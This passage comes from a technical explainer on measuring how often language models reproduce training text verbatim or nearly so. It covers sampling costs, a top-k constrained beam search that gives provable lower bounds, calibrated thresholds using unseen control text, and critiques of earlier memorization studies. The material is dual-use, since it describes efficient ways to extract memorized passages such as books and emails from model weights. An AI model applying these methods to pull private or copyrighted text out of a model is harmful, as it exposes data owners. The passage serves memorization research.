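| 0.1 | 29 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 | 9,990,000 |

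The formula determines how many hits an estimate needs. M samples contain M × p_ε hits on average, so a 10 percent standard error takes about 100 hits and a 1 percent standard error about 10,000, however rare the near-copies are. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Roughly a third of estimates will miss the true value by more than the standard error.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tried this on one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B and a tolerance of 5 edits. They made three runs of up to 10,000 samples each. After the first 10 samples of each run, 30 in total, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0 to more than 0.10, so the model might never reproduce the passage, or might do so once in ten queries. The estimate settled near 0.01 only after thousands of samples.

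A tester needs 100,000 samples only for a precise estimate right at the threshold, and could stop much earlier for a passage that produces a hit every few queries. A few thousand samples are usually enough to tell whether p_ε exceeds 0.001, unless it is close to that threshold. But most training passages are not extractable, so the tester would draw those few thousand samples for nearly every passage and see no hits.

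### The cost in computation

The number of processed tokens can measure how much computation sampling takes, as it does for teacher forcing and greedy decoding. The software can process the 50-token prefix once and reuse the stored result for every sample. Each continuation then takes another 49 tokens, so M samples take 50 + 49M tokens.

| Measurement for one passage | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
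| Exact probability by teacher forcing | 100 |
| 3,000 samples, to detect a near-copy at 0.001 | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples, to estimate 0.001 within 10% | 4,900,050 |

Detection takes about 1,500 times as much computation as calculating the exact probability, and a reliable estimate takes about 49,000 times as much. Drawing 100,000 samples for each of 10,000 passages, the number in the Enron sample, would produce a billion continuations and require processing 49 billion tokens. These figures are somewhat low, because standard software often processes the prefix again for every batch of samples.

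Counting hits also makes no use of information that a tester with the weights already has. The model computes a probability for every token it generates, so the tester knows a continuation's exact probability the first time it appears, and drawing it again adds no information. For the LLaMA 1 *Gatsby* passage, three known continuations are enough to prove that p_ε is at least 0.3579, with no sampling error. Most of the computation goes into finding such continuations, and random sampling is slow at this because it keeps returning texts that are too far from the target or that it has already produced.

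## Beam search as a lower bound on extraction risk

A tester who has the model's weights can search for near-copies of a passage directly instead of sampling at random until they appear. If the model has memorized the passage, the exact text and its close variants should be among the most probable continuations of the prefix, and beam search is a standard method for finding probable continuations. In a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues modified beam search so that every text it returns comes with its exact probability under the chosen decoding scheme. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies among those texts gives a guaranteed minimum for p_ε. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

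### Ordinary beam search

Greedy decoding follows a single text and never reconsiders a choice. An exhaustive search would score every possible text, but with 40 possible tokens at each of 50 positions there are about 10⁸⁰ of them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, places beam search between these extremes. The search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, the beam width B, and extends them in parallel. Each step has three parts:

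1. The model computes the next-token distribution for each partial text.
2. The search extends each partial text by every token in the vocabulary and multiplies its probability by that of the new token.
3. The search ranks all the extended texts by probability, keeps the best B and discards the rest.

With B = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the third part keeps 20 of the 640,000 candidate texts. After the last token, the search returns the B remaining texts. Beam search with B = 1 is greedy decoding.

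Keeping even one extra partial text can fix a mistake that greedy decoding makes. In the earlier example, greedy decoding chose the opening token with probability 0.55 and so missed a text with probability 0.45. A beam of two keeps both opening tokens, and one step later the text with probability 0.45 ranks first.

Beam search goes back to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 dissertation on HARPY, a speech recognition system. According to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many machine translation systems used variants of the method before neural networks became dominant in the field, and it remained the usual choice afterwards.

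Beam search can miss the most probable text, because that text may start with tokens that rank too low to stay in the beam. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) compared it with a slower, exact search on neural translation models and found that beam search missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. These errors often improved the translations, since the most probable output was frequently empty.

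When measuring extraction, every text must have the same length as the target suffix, so empty outputs are not a problem. Missing the single most probable text need not matter much either, because the tester wants the total probability of many texts near the target. Beam search's tendency to return many versions of nearly the same text, a common complaint in other uses, helps when counting near-copies.

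### Scoring texts under top-k sampling

Ordinary beam search scores texts with the model's own distribution, but a user who samples with top-k draws from a different one. The sum of these scores could therefore be too low, or could even exceed p_ε by including near-copies that top-k sampling cannot produce.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues call their version top-k constrained beam search, or k-CBS. With their main settings of B = 20, k = 40 and 50 tokens each of prefix and suffix, it works as follows:

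1. The model processes the prefix once. The search takes the 40 most probable next tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and keeps the best 20 as one-token partial texts.
2. At each later position, the search extends each of the 20 partial texts by its own top 40 tokens, which gives 800 candidates.
3. The search scores each candidate by adding the logarithm of the new token's rescaled probability to the score of the partial text it came from.
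4. The search removes any candidate that has just ended with an end-of-text token, since it can't reach 50 tokens. It then keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
5. At the 50th position, the search skips this cut and returns all 800 texts with their probabilities.
6. The software measures each text's distance from the target suffix and adds up the probabilities of those within the tolerance ε.

In symbols, with q again standing for the probability after rescaling, the update in the third step is:

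ln P(longer text | prefix) = ln P(partial text | prefix) + ln q(new token | prefix, partial text)

Each partial text needs its own rescaling, because the top 40 tokens may cover 99 percent of the probability after one text and 70 percent after another. Without it, the search would rank candidates from different partial texts on different scales.

Skipping the last cut takes no extra computation, because the search has already calculated the probability of all 800 texts. The 40 extensions of each partial text divide its probability among them, so the 800 texts have the same total probability as the 20 they came from. A last cut to 20 would discard part of that total. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that skipping it adds few extractable passages overall but can raise the result a lot for an individual passage.

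The procedure does not use the target suffix until the sixth step, so a tester can run the search once and apply several tolerances or distance measures to the same 800 texts.

### A worked example

Suppose the target suffix is "the green light", with one token per word, and the tolerance is one substitution. Let B = k = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, only two tokens have nonzero probability at each step, so the top-k rule changes nothing.

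The first word is "the" with probability 0.9 or "a" with probability 0.1, and the beam has room for both. After "the", the next word is "green" (0.7) or "blue" (0.3). After "a", it is "green" (0.6) or "small" (0.4). Multiplying gives four candidates for two places:

| Two-word text | Calculation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the green | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 | kept |
| the blue | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 | kept |
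| a green | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 | dropped |
| a small | 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.04 | dropped |

After "the green", the last word is "light" (0.8) or "lamp" (0.2). After "the blue", it is "light" (0.5) or "sky" (0.5). The search returns all four texts:

| Returned text | Calculation | Probability | Substitutions | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the green light | 0.63 × 0.8 | 0.504 | 0 | yes |
| the green lamp | 0.63 × 0.2 | 0.126 | 1 | yes |
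| the blue light | 0.27 × 0.5 | 0.135 | 1 | yes |
| the blue sky | 0.27 × 0.5 | 0.135 | 2 | no |

The lower bound is 0.504 + 0.126 + 0.135 = 0.765. The exact copy alone accounts for 0.504, so counting near-copies raises the measured risk by about half.

The search missed one near-copy, "a green light", which is one substitution from the target. It dropped "a green" at the second step, and the model would have continued that text with "light" 90 percent of the time. The near-copy therefore has a probability of 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054. No other text within the tolerance is possible, so the true value is 0.765 + 0.054 = 0.819, and the bound of 0.765 is 93 percent of it.

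If the search had kept only two texts after the last step, it would have removed "the green lamp" and one of the two texts tied at 0.135, and the bound would have been at most 0.639.

### Why the bound never exceeds the true value

Let S be the set of all texts within the tolerance. Let F be the texts in S that the search returned. The near-copy extraction probability p_ε is the total probability of S, and the bound is the sum of the scores of the texts in F.

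Each score is the logarithm of the text's true probability under top-k sampling. The search starts at ln 1 = 0 and adds ln q for each token, which gives ln P(v | prefix).

The search also never returns the same sequence of tokens twice. The beam starts with only the prefix, so it contains no duplicates at first. At each later step, two extensions of the same partial text differ in their last token, and extensions of different partial texts differ in an earlier token, because all partial texts at a given step have the same length. So no step introduces a duplicate.

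The sum over S therefore splits into two parts:

p_ε = (sum over F) + (sum over the texts in S that the search missed)

Probabilities are never negative, so the second part is at least zero and the first part, which is the bound, is at most p_ε. In the worked example, the first part is 0.765 and the second is 0.054.

Two different token sequences can spell the same characters, for instance when a model can write a word as one token or as two. The sum correctly includes both, because a single query can return only one of them.

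The bound is valid no matter how the search chooses which partial texts to keep, though a bad rule or a random choice would probably make it much lower. Beam search makes no random choices, so its result has no sampling error.

Generating a text token by token can give it a slightly different probability than scoring it in one pass, because the computer rounds at different points. This can move a passage across the 0.001 threshold if its probability is almost exactly 0.001.

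### Stopping early

Most training passages are not extractable, and for many of them the search can stop before the 50th token. Adding tokens to a text never raises its probability, so if the most probable text in the beam has probability m, each of the B·k texts at the end has probability at most m, and the bound is at most B·k·m. Once m falls below the threshold divided by B·k, the bound can't reach the threshold, so the search stops and reports zero.

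With B = 20, k = 40 and a threshold of 0.001, the search stops when the probability of the best partial text falls below 0.00000125. If that probability halves with each token, which is not typical of memorized or very predictable text, the search stops at the 20th token.

The rule is more cautious than it needs to be. The extensions of a partial text can't have more total probability than the text itself, so the final bound can't exceed the current total probability of the 20 partial texts. The search could stop as soon as that total falls below 0.001, which in the same example happens by the 15th token at the latest.

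Stopping early shows only that this search will not find enough probability. The passage may still be extractable, because the search may already have dropped a partial text that led to it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note the same limitation.

### The cost compared with sampling

With beam search, the model processes the 50 prefix tokens once and then 20 tokens at each of 49 positions, one for each partial text, for a total of 50 + 49 × 20 = 1,030 tokens. Generating 20 random samples requires processing the same number of tokens but yields at most 20 different texts, compared with up to 800 from beam search.

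| Method | Tokens processed | Texts obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | 1 |
| Teacher forcing | 100 | 1, the exact copy |
| Constrained beam search, B = 20 | 1,030 | up to 800, all different |
| 20 samples | 1,030 | 20, with possible repeats |
| 3,000 samples, to detect a near-copy at 0.001 | 147,050 | 3,000, with possible repeats |
| 100,000 samples, to estimate 0.001 within 10% | 4,900,050 | 100,000, with possible repeats |

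Beam search takes about 10 times as much computation as greedy decoding. Sampling takes about 140 times as much as beam search to detect a near-copy at the threshold, and about 4,800 times as much to estimate its probability reliably. The gap is smaller for passages that the model reproduces often. When p_ε is 0.1, an estimate within 10 percent takes only 900 samples, though this is still about 43 times as much computation as beam search. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the probability, while beam search gives only a lower bound.

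Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compared the beam-search bound with a sampling estimate for the same *Gatsby* passage, using Llama 2 7B. The bound was about 0.01, or 89.4 percent of the average estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples. Those runs contain roughly 300 hits in total, so the sampling estimate is uncertain by 5 or 6 percent. Drawing twenty samples takes the same computation as the search, and it produced no hits. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one passage.

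The number of tokens processed is a fair measure of the arithmetic involved. Attention to earlier tokens adds only about 0.4 percent to the computation for 100-token texts in a model the size of Llama 2 7B.

Actual running times differ more than the token counts suggest. Beam search, like greedy decoding, has to process the positions in order, which makes it slower relative to teacher forcing. It also needs about 20 times as much memory per passage as greedy decoding to store intermediate results, which limits how many passages a graphics processor can handle at once. Software usually processes passages in batches, and each batch takes as long as its slowest passage, even if others stop early. These overheads take up a larger share of the running time for small models than for large ones.

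### Using nucleus sampling instead

The proof works for any decoding scheme that gives each text a definite probability. Sampling at temperature T requires only dividing the logits by T before the rescaling. For nucleus sampling, the search extends each partial text only by the tokens the scheme keeps at that point, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

In the worked example, nucleus sampling with a total of 0.75 would change the result. "The" has a probability of 0.9 and reaches the total alone, so its rescaled probability is 1 and "a" becomes impossible. After "the", "green" has a probability of only 0.7, so "blue" stays in as well. After "the green", "light" reaches the total alone. Sampling can now produce only three texts: "the green light" with probability 0.7, and "the blue light" and "the blue sky" with 0.15 each. The bound is 0.85, which equals the true value because the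 search did not have to drop anything.

This variant is difficult in practice because the number of extensions varies. When the model is confident, a partial text may have one extension, but when many tokens are about equally likely, it may have thousands. Keeping only the best B at each step limits how many partial texts the model has to process, but the search still has to score and sort all the candidates. At the last step it returns all of them, and their number is unpredictable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe this variant but did not run it. They used top-k throughout, partly because earlier measurements of exact copies had used it.

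### Why memorized text tends to stay in the beam

The proof does not show that the search is useful, because a bound of zero is always valid. The argument for its usefulness starts from the fact that a 50-token text is normally very improbable. For such a text to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, so very few of its tokens can be unlikely.

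Suppose c of the 50 tokens have a probability of α or less. The other tokens contribute a factor of at most 1 each, so the whole text has a probability of at most α^c. This has to be at least 0.001, and taking logarithms gives:

c ≤ ln(0.001) / ln(α)

For α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 9.97, so at most 9 tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. A tenth such token would lower the probability of the whole text to at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, even if the other 40 tokens each had a probability of 1.

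A token's rank among the model's candidates also limits its probability. The token ranked R-th can have a probability of at most 1/R, because the R − 1 tokens above it are at least as probable and the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. Replacing α with 1/R gives the second part of the table.

| Kind of token | Most that a 50-token text with probability 0.001 can contain |
|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 or less | 9 |
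| Probability 0.1 or less | 3 |
| Not the model's first choice | 9 |
| Outside the model's top 10 | 2 |
| The model's 40th choice | 1 |

A text this probable must therefore follow the model's first choice at 41 or more of the 50 positions. These worst cases assume that every other token is certain, so real texts at this level have even fewer unlikely tokens. Beam search searches among such texts because it extends those that have followed the model's top choices most closely.

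The limits are somewhat looser when a passage reaches the threshold only because the probabilities of many near-copies are added together. A near-copy with a probability of 0.0001 has a geometric mean probability of about 0.83 per token, and at most 13 of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less.

None of this proves that a particular text stays in the beam, since that depends on how probable its competitors are. But a text must survive if its probability stays above 1/(B + 1) at every step. If the search dropped it at some step, at least B other candidates of the same length would have to be at least as probable. These B + 1 different candidates would each have a probability above 1/(B + 1), so their total would exceed 1. That is impossible, because the output of a single query can begin with only one of them.

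A text's probability never rises as tokens are added, so if the finished text is above a probability threshold, every prefix of it was too. With a beam width of B = 20, the search always returns every 50-token text with a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048. Sampling would need about 60 queries to have a 95 percent chance of producing a text at that threshold at least once.

The guarantee covers only part of what the search finds. For LLaMA 1 13B and the *Gatsby* passage, with its 32-token suffix, the bound reaches 0.716, five times the probability of the exact copy. Four near-copies with probabilities above 1/21 account for 0.411 of this. The remaining 0.304 comes from less probable texts that the search could have dropped. The ten most probable texts differ from the original only in small details such as punctuation. Allowing one edit instead of five would lower the bound to 0.468.

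### What the search can miss

A near-copy with a probability below 1/(B + 1) may not survive beam search, and most extractable passages have no single continuation above that level. Suppose the first token of a suffix has a probability of only 0.01 and is the model's 25th choice, perhaps because the prefix ends at a paragraph break, and every later token has a probability of 1. Sampling would return the passage once in 100 queries on average, which is ten times the threshold rate of 0.001. A beam of width 20 drops the first token immediately, and if the other opening tokens lead to unrelated texts, the lower bound is zero.

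Teacher forcing gives the true probability of an exact copy, so it can be used to measure how often beam search misses one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran both methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the OLMo 2 models.

| Model | Extractable by teacher forcing | Extractable by beam search | Missed by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.69% | 0.55% | 14 passages |
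| OLMo 2 13B | 1.02% | 0.87% | 16 passages |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.61% | 1.42% | 19 passages |

Beam search recovered 80 to 88 percent of the passages that could be extracted verbatim. The exact copies it missed had relatively low probabilities, and rounding explains some of the difference. This check does not measure how much near-copy probability the search misses, because the true value of p_ε is unknown for these passages.

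The passages that beam search misses also affect comparisons between models. Measured by teacher forcing, the 32-billion-weight model's extraction rate for exact copies is 2.3 times that of the 7-billion-weight model. Beam search gives a ratio of 2.6 because it misses a larger share of the smaller model's passages. A higher lower bound does not prove a higher true extraction rate, so a small difference between models may come from the search.

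Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues describe the bound as a stand-in for the true probability, and researchers use it that way. This is reasonable when the bound is high. A bound of 0.7 shows that a passage is at serious risk, whatever the search missed. A bound of zero is much weaker evidence of low risk, because it can mean either that the model almost never produces the passage or that the search dropped it.

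If the beam misses the exact copy, the tester can compute that copy's probability with teacher forcing and add it to the sum. Teacher forcing adds only 100 tokens to the 1,030. The total is still a valid lower bound, apart from rounding, because the sum did not already include the exact copy.

Missed near-copies are harder to recover, partly because the search ignores the target while it runs. It keeps the 20 most probable partial texts, including some that already differ from the target too much to count as near-copies. In a test on *Winnie the Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, teacher forcing found 668 passages with an extractable exact copy and beam search found 624. Beam search had dropped the missing copies in favor of more probable partial texts, many of which led to something other than an exact copy.

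## Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can give a passage a high probability without having memorized it. After the sequence of numbers from 1 to 40, the next numbers are almost certain, and lists, templates and legal boilerplate can be nearly as predictable. Teacher forcing and beam search measure only how probable a passage is, so neither can distinguish memorized text from predictable text. Telling them apart requires comparing the passage with similar text from outside the training data, which the model can't have memorized.

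In a deliberately absurd test, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. The model reproduced 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages it had never seen, because it was copying from the prompt. Without the unseen passages, the first result would have looked like memorization on a huge scale.

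### Where the 0.001 threshold came from

The threshold of 0.001 comes from the 2025 study of books by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, who based it on the probabilities that models gave to text outside their training data. They chose a conservative value because researchers in this field would rather miss some memorized passages than claim memorization wrongly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues regard comparisons with unseen text as informal sanity checks. The comparison showed that models reproduce unseen text much less often, but it did not provide a rule with a known error rate.

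For the beam-search study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked the threshold again with three held-out controls. They tested the Pythia models on 2,000 legitimate emails from a 2007 spam-filtering collection, after removing messages that contained news articles, because copies of the articles were probably in the training data. They tested the Llama models on the first three chapters of *The People's Dictator*, an openly licensed book from 2025, which gave 10,457 passages with the Llama 2 tokenizer. None of the emails or book passages counted as extractable.

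Those counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Finding no hits in 2,000 emails shows only that the true rate is below about 0.15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The book passages start 20 characters apart, so neighboring ones share most of their text. At about four characters per token, the chapters contain only around a thousand non-overlapping 50-token suffixes, all from one book.

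The third control, for the OLMo 2 models, was less clean. It consisted of the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after December 2023, the cutoff for the Wikipedia text in the training data. With near-copies included, three of these pages counted as extractable from the 7-billion-weight model, two from the 13-billion-weight model and five from the 32-billion-weight model. Those five include all the pages extractable from the smaller models.

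### Two of the five Wikipedia hits

One hit is a 2025 page about the provincial board of Maguindanao del Sur, a province in the Philippines. The opening names the board and begins to explain how voters elect it. Given this opening, the 32-billion-weight model generated the exact original suffix, even under greedy decoding. The suffix describes two districts with five seats each, how many names a voter can choose, and the vice governor's power to break ties. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found the same template on about 80 Wikipedia pages about provincial boards. Editors had created most of these pages in August 2020 and some as early as 2011.

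Another is a page from January 2026 listing the films that countries submitted for Best International Feature Film at the 98th Academy Awards. Its opening explains what the award is and who oversees it. Wikipedia has a similar list for each year's awards, going back at least to a page from August 2012, and the introductions are identical or nearly so. All three models produced near-copies. The 13-billion-weight model's greedy output differed from the original by one token. It had "Award Committee" instead of "Executive Committee".

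Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that all five hits are real extraction, because the text was older than the pages. This explanation is convincing for these two pages. OLMo 2 was trained on Wikipedia, where the wording had been for years, in one case on dozens of pages, so the models had learned it.

Even with this explanation, the control is flawed, because Cooper, Lemley and colleagues looked for older copies only after a page had produced a hit. Text that a model predicts this well will usually resemble something older, so the control can hardly fail if every such hit is discounted. Removing news articles from the emails before the test was a better procedure. They also traced the wording through Wikipedia's records and other websites, but searching OLMo 2's public training data would have been more direct.

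A third hit, a page about a 2015 truck race, is hard to classify as memorized or predictable. It follows a template common to hundreds of racing articles, but the suffix also contains the date, the track and the number of laps. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues cite no older copy of the whole passage. The model may have combined a memorized template with facts it had learned elsewhere.

The dispute makes little difference to the overall extraction rate. Even if all five hits were false alarms, the control rate would be 0.1 percent, compared with 2.57 percent for training pages. The dispute matters much more to anyone trying to prove that a developer trained on a particular page. The model reproduced the provincial board page without having been trained on it, so a hit can show that a model learned some wording but not which source it came from.

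### Setting a threshold with a known error rate

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replace the informal check with a conformal test, a standard statistical method based on ranking. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects N control passages from outside the training data, choosing them in the same way as the passages under test. They should match in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
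2. The tester fixes the model, the decoding scheme, the prompts and the method of scoring before seeing any results. The score can be the exact extraction probability or the beam-search bound.
3. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, the chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized, and calculates K = α(N + 1), rounded down.
4. The K-th highest control score becomes the threshold. A passage counts as memorized only if its score is strictly higher.

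With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1 percent, K is 5.001 rounded down, or 5, so a passage has to beat the fifth-highest control.

The guarantee follows from how an unseen passage would rank among the controls. If the tested passage is unseen and drawn in the same way as the 5,000 controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places when ranked with them. To beat the fifth-highest control, it must be in the top five, and the chance of that is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1 percent. Ties can only lower the chance, because a tied passage does not pass. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores.

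The same ranking gives each passage a p-value, which is the chance that an unseen passage would rank at least as high:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If three of the 5,000 controls match or beat a passage, its p-value is 4/5,001, or 0.08 percent. The lowest possible p-value with 5,000 controls is 1/5,001, so meeting a stricter threshold than that requires more controls.

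Anything that makes seen and unseen text equally easy to reproduce also raises the threshold for memorization. For example, if the prompt contained a passage and told the model to repeat it, the controls would score as high as the training passages, and the test would not classify any passage as memorized.

The error rate is an average over all the control samples a tester might draw. With 5,000 controls and K = 5, the true rate is between 0.03 and 0.2 percent for 95 percent of samples. The error rate also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who ran 5,000 unseen passages through the test would expect about five false alarms.

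### Short matches and long ones

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data, dated 2021 to 2023, and 5,000 control passages from pages dated 2024. Every prefix had 50 tokens. The last two columns of the table use top-k sampling with k = 40 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The calibrated rate is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate.

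| Suffix length | Greedy copies, training pages | Greedy copies, controls | Threshold | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.8% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The model appears to reproduce ten times as many training passages with 10-token suffixes as with 50-token suffixes, but the controls account for roughly 24 percent of that rate. Many short continuations are easy to guess, so a passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls. With 50-token suffixes, the controls almost never score highly, and even a probability of one in 100,000 is unusual. The longer test therefore finds more memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer passages.

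For 50-token suffixes from this model, the usual threshold of 0.001 is about 110 times higher than necessary at this error rate. This supports the earlier choice as cautious for long suffixes, but the same threshold would be much too low for 10-token suffixes.

Larger models are better at guessing, so the calibrated test needs a separate threshold for each model. With sampling from the full distribution and a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, the calibrated rates were 2.74 percent for the model with 7 billion weights, 3.68 percent for the one with 13 billion and 3.70 percent for the one with 32 billion. The two larger models were effectively tied, although the largest was clearly ahead when the test allowed 1 percent false positives.

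These controls contained older text too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues identified 12 contaminated passages, including the only two that the model gave a probability above 0.001. They kept these passages in the main results because a contaminated control can only raise the threshold and hide memorization. At the strictest setting, where a single control sets the threshold, removing the 12 passages raised the calibrated rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

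Wrongly removing a high-scoring control, however, lowers the threshold and lets more false positives through. Removing templated pages from the controls but not from the training passages also makes the two samples less alike.

Dates create another mismatch between the groups. Pages from 2021 to 2023 are more likely to describe people and events that also appear elsewhere in the training data, while pages from 2024 contain more facts that could not have been in it. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect learned facts about the subject rather than memorized wording. This is a bigger problem for a ten-token suffix, which may be little more than a name and a date, than for 50 tokens of exact prose.

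### A threshold for a single book

A publisher may want to know how much of one particular book a model has memorized. The ranking argument doesn't work in this case, because the passages overlap and are not a random sample. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. They scored all the overlapping passages in each book. They then took the highest probability in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the older book.

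The newer books also quoted older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama certainly had many chances to learn. The researchers removed such passages from the controls after tracing each one to an earlier source. The table gives the 70-billion-weight model's results for exact copies.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of text above it |
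|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The model was trained on *Killer Instinct*, but only one passage from it scored above the threshold, and the book's probabilities look much like those of the newer book. If the method simply favored older books, *Killer Instinct* should have stood out as well.

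Each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book, so it could easily have been higher or lower, and it comes with no error rate. The main result does not depend on the exact thresholds. Raising each one 100,000-fold still leaves 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* above it.

Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. Passages with a 95 percent chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 queries cover only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. A threshold calibrated this way is suited to showing what the weights encode, while the 0.001 threshold better reflects what a user could obtain.

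### Earlier claims without a matched comparison

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that several studies overstated extraction because they counted short matches and did not test the models on unseen text. One is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that fine-tuning makes models recall copyrighted books. Its main measure counts every matching run of five or more words. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied names and phrases that then counted as matches, although the study excluded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with unseen books, so it is unknown how much of the reported recall such a test would rule out.

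They did test another method, from *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It searches automatically for a prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model output a given text. The text counts as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens than the text. For Llama 2 13B, the search found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky about missing the shots you don't take.

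It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The prompt contained several words from the remark. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had to change the criterion for success, because prompts that the original software accepted often failed to produce the text. A single example under a modified criterion shows that false positives are possible, but not how common they are. The original study's method never succeeded on its controls, but those were random strings and news sentences tested on different models.

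Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also object to arguments that, because models can complete text they were never trained on, extraction is poor evidence of memorization.

### Completing text after its removal

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment behind that objection. Liu and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model the first 25 and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25. The 1.6-billion-weight model completed 151,598 of these sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of those completed sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

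Near-duplicates explained most of the completions. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of these sequences and found slightly different versions of every one, which exact deletion had left in place. When they used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new model completed only about 1 percent of the targets. The targets it still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a passage.

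The results show a problem with a common definition of membership, under which a text counts as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with that data. Setting n to 50 misses near-duplicates from which a model can learn the same passage, while setting it to 5 makes an otherwise new text a member if it contains a stock phrase. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of n works well.

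Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate should count as training data, so completing one is ordinary memorization. They define a text as a member if the training data contains any sequence within a chosen edit distance of it. This definition can explain most of the 40 percent, but not the remaining 1 percent. Two 50-token texts within five edits of each other must share a run of at least eight tokens, so the strict filter had already removed all such near-copies. Predictability is a better explanation for the remaining cases, and matched controls would detect it.

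The two groups disagree less than the reply suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves report that the texts a model completes are usually ones it was trained on, and they mainly criticize the n-gram definition.

The problem raised by their second experiment is harder to solve with a better distance measure. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including an excerpt from a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one variant, they replaced each token with a random token with 50% probability, choosing different positions in each version. No version was readable, and long runs of original tokens were very unlikely. After fine-tuning on corrupted versions of a post about tokenization, even a model with 0.5 billion weights completed the original word for word.

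The model had pieced the text together from fragments spread over many versions. Allowing five edits would not be enough to identify those versions as copies, because about 25 of every 50 tokens differ from the original.

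## What the beam-search measurements found

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the beam search on Wikipedia articles, Enron emails and public-domain books from the training data. Counting near-copies raised the extraction rate for all three. On Wikipedia, the largest model's rate rose from 1.42 to 2.57 percent, and for one novel almost a third of the tested passages counted as extractable. Hardly any held-out text passed the same threshold of 0.001, so most of the extractable passages are good evidence of memorization.

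Every run in the table below used the study's main settings, including the tolerance of five edits. The Wikipedia and email runs used the first 100 tokens of each of 10,000 articles and 10,000 emails. Openings tend to be more formulaic than the rest of a document, so the rates may not hold for later text.

The measurements for the books in the table used a pruned version of the search. It discards a partial text as soon as no ending could bring it within five edits of the target suffix, which leaves room in the beam for texts that can still become near-copies. Pruning does not change how the search calculates probabilities, so the sum is still a lower bound.

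| Text | Model | Passages | Greedy, exact | Teacher forcing, exact | Beam search, exact | Beam search, up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | OLMo 2 13B | 10,000 | 0.33% | 1.02% | 0.87% | 1.88% |
| Wikipedia | OLMo 2 32B | 10,000 | 0.61% | 1.61% | 1.42% | 2.57% |
| Enron emails | Pythia 12B | 10,000 | 3.84% | 6.52% | 6.10% | 7.80% |
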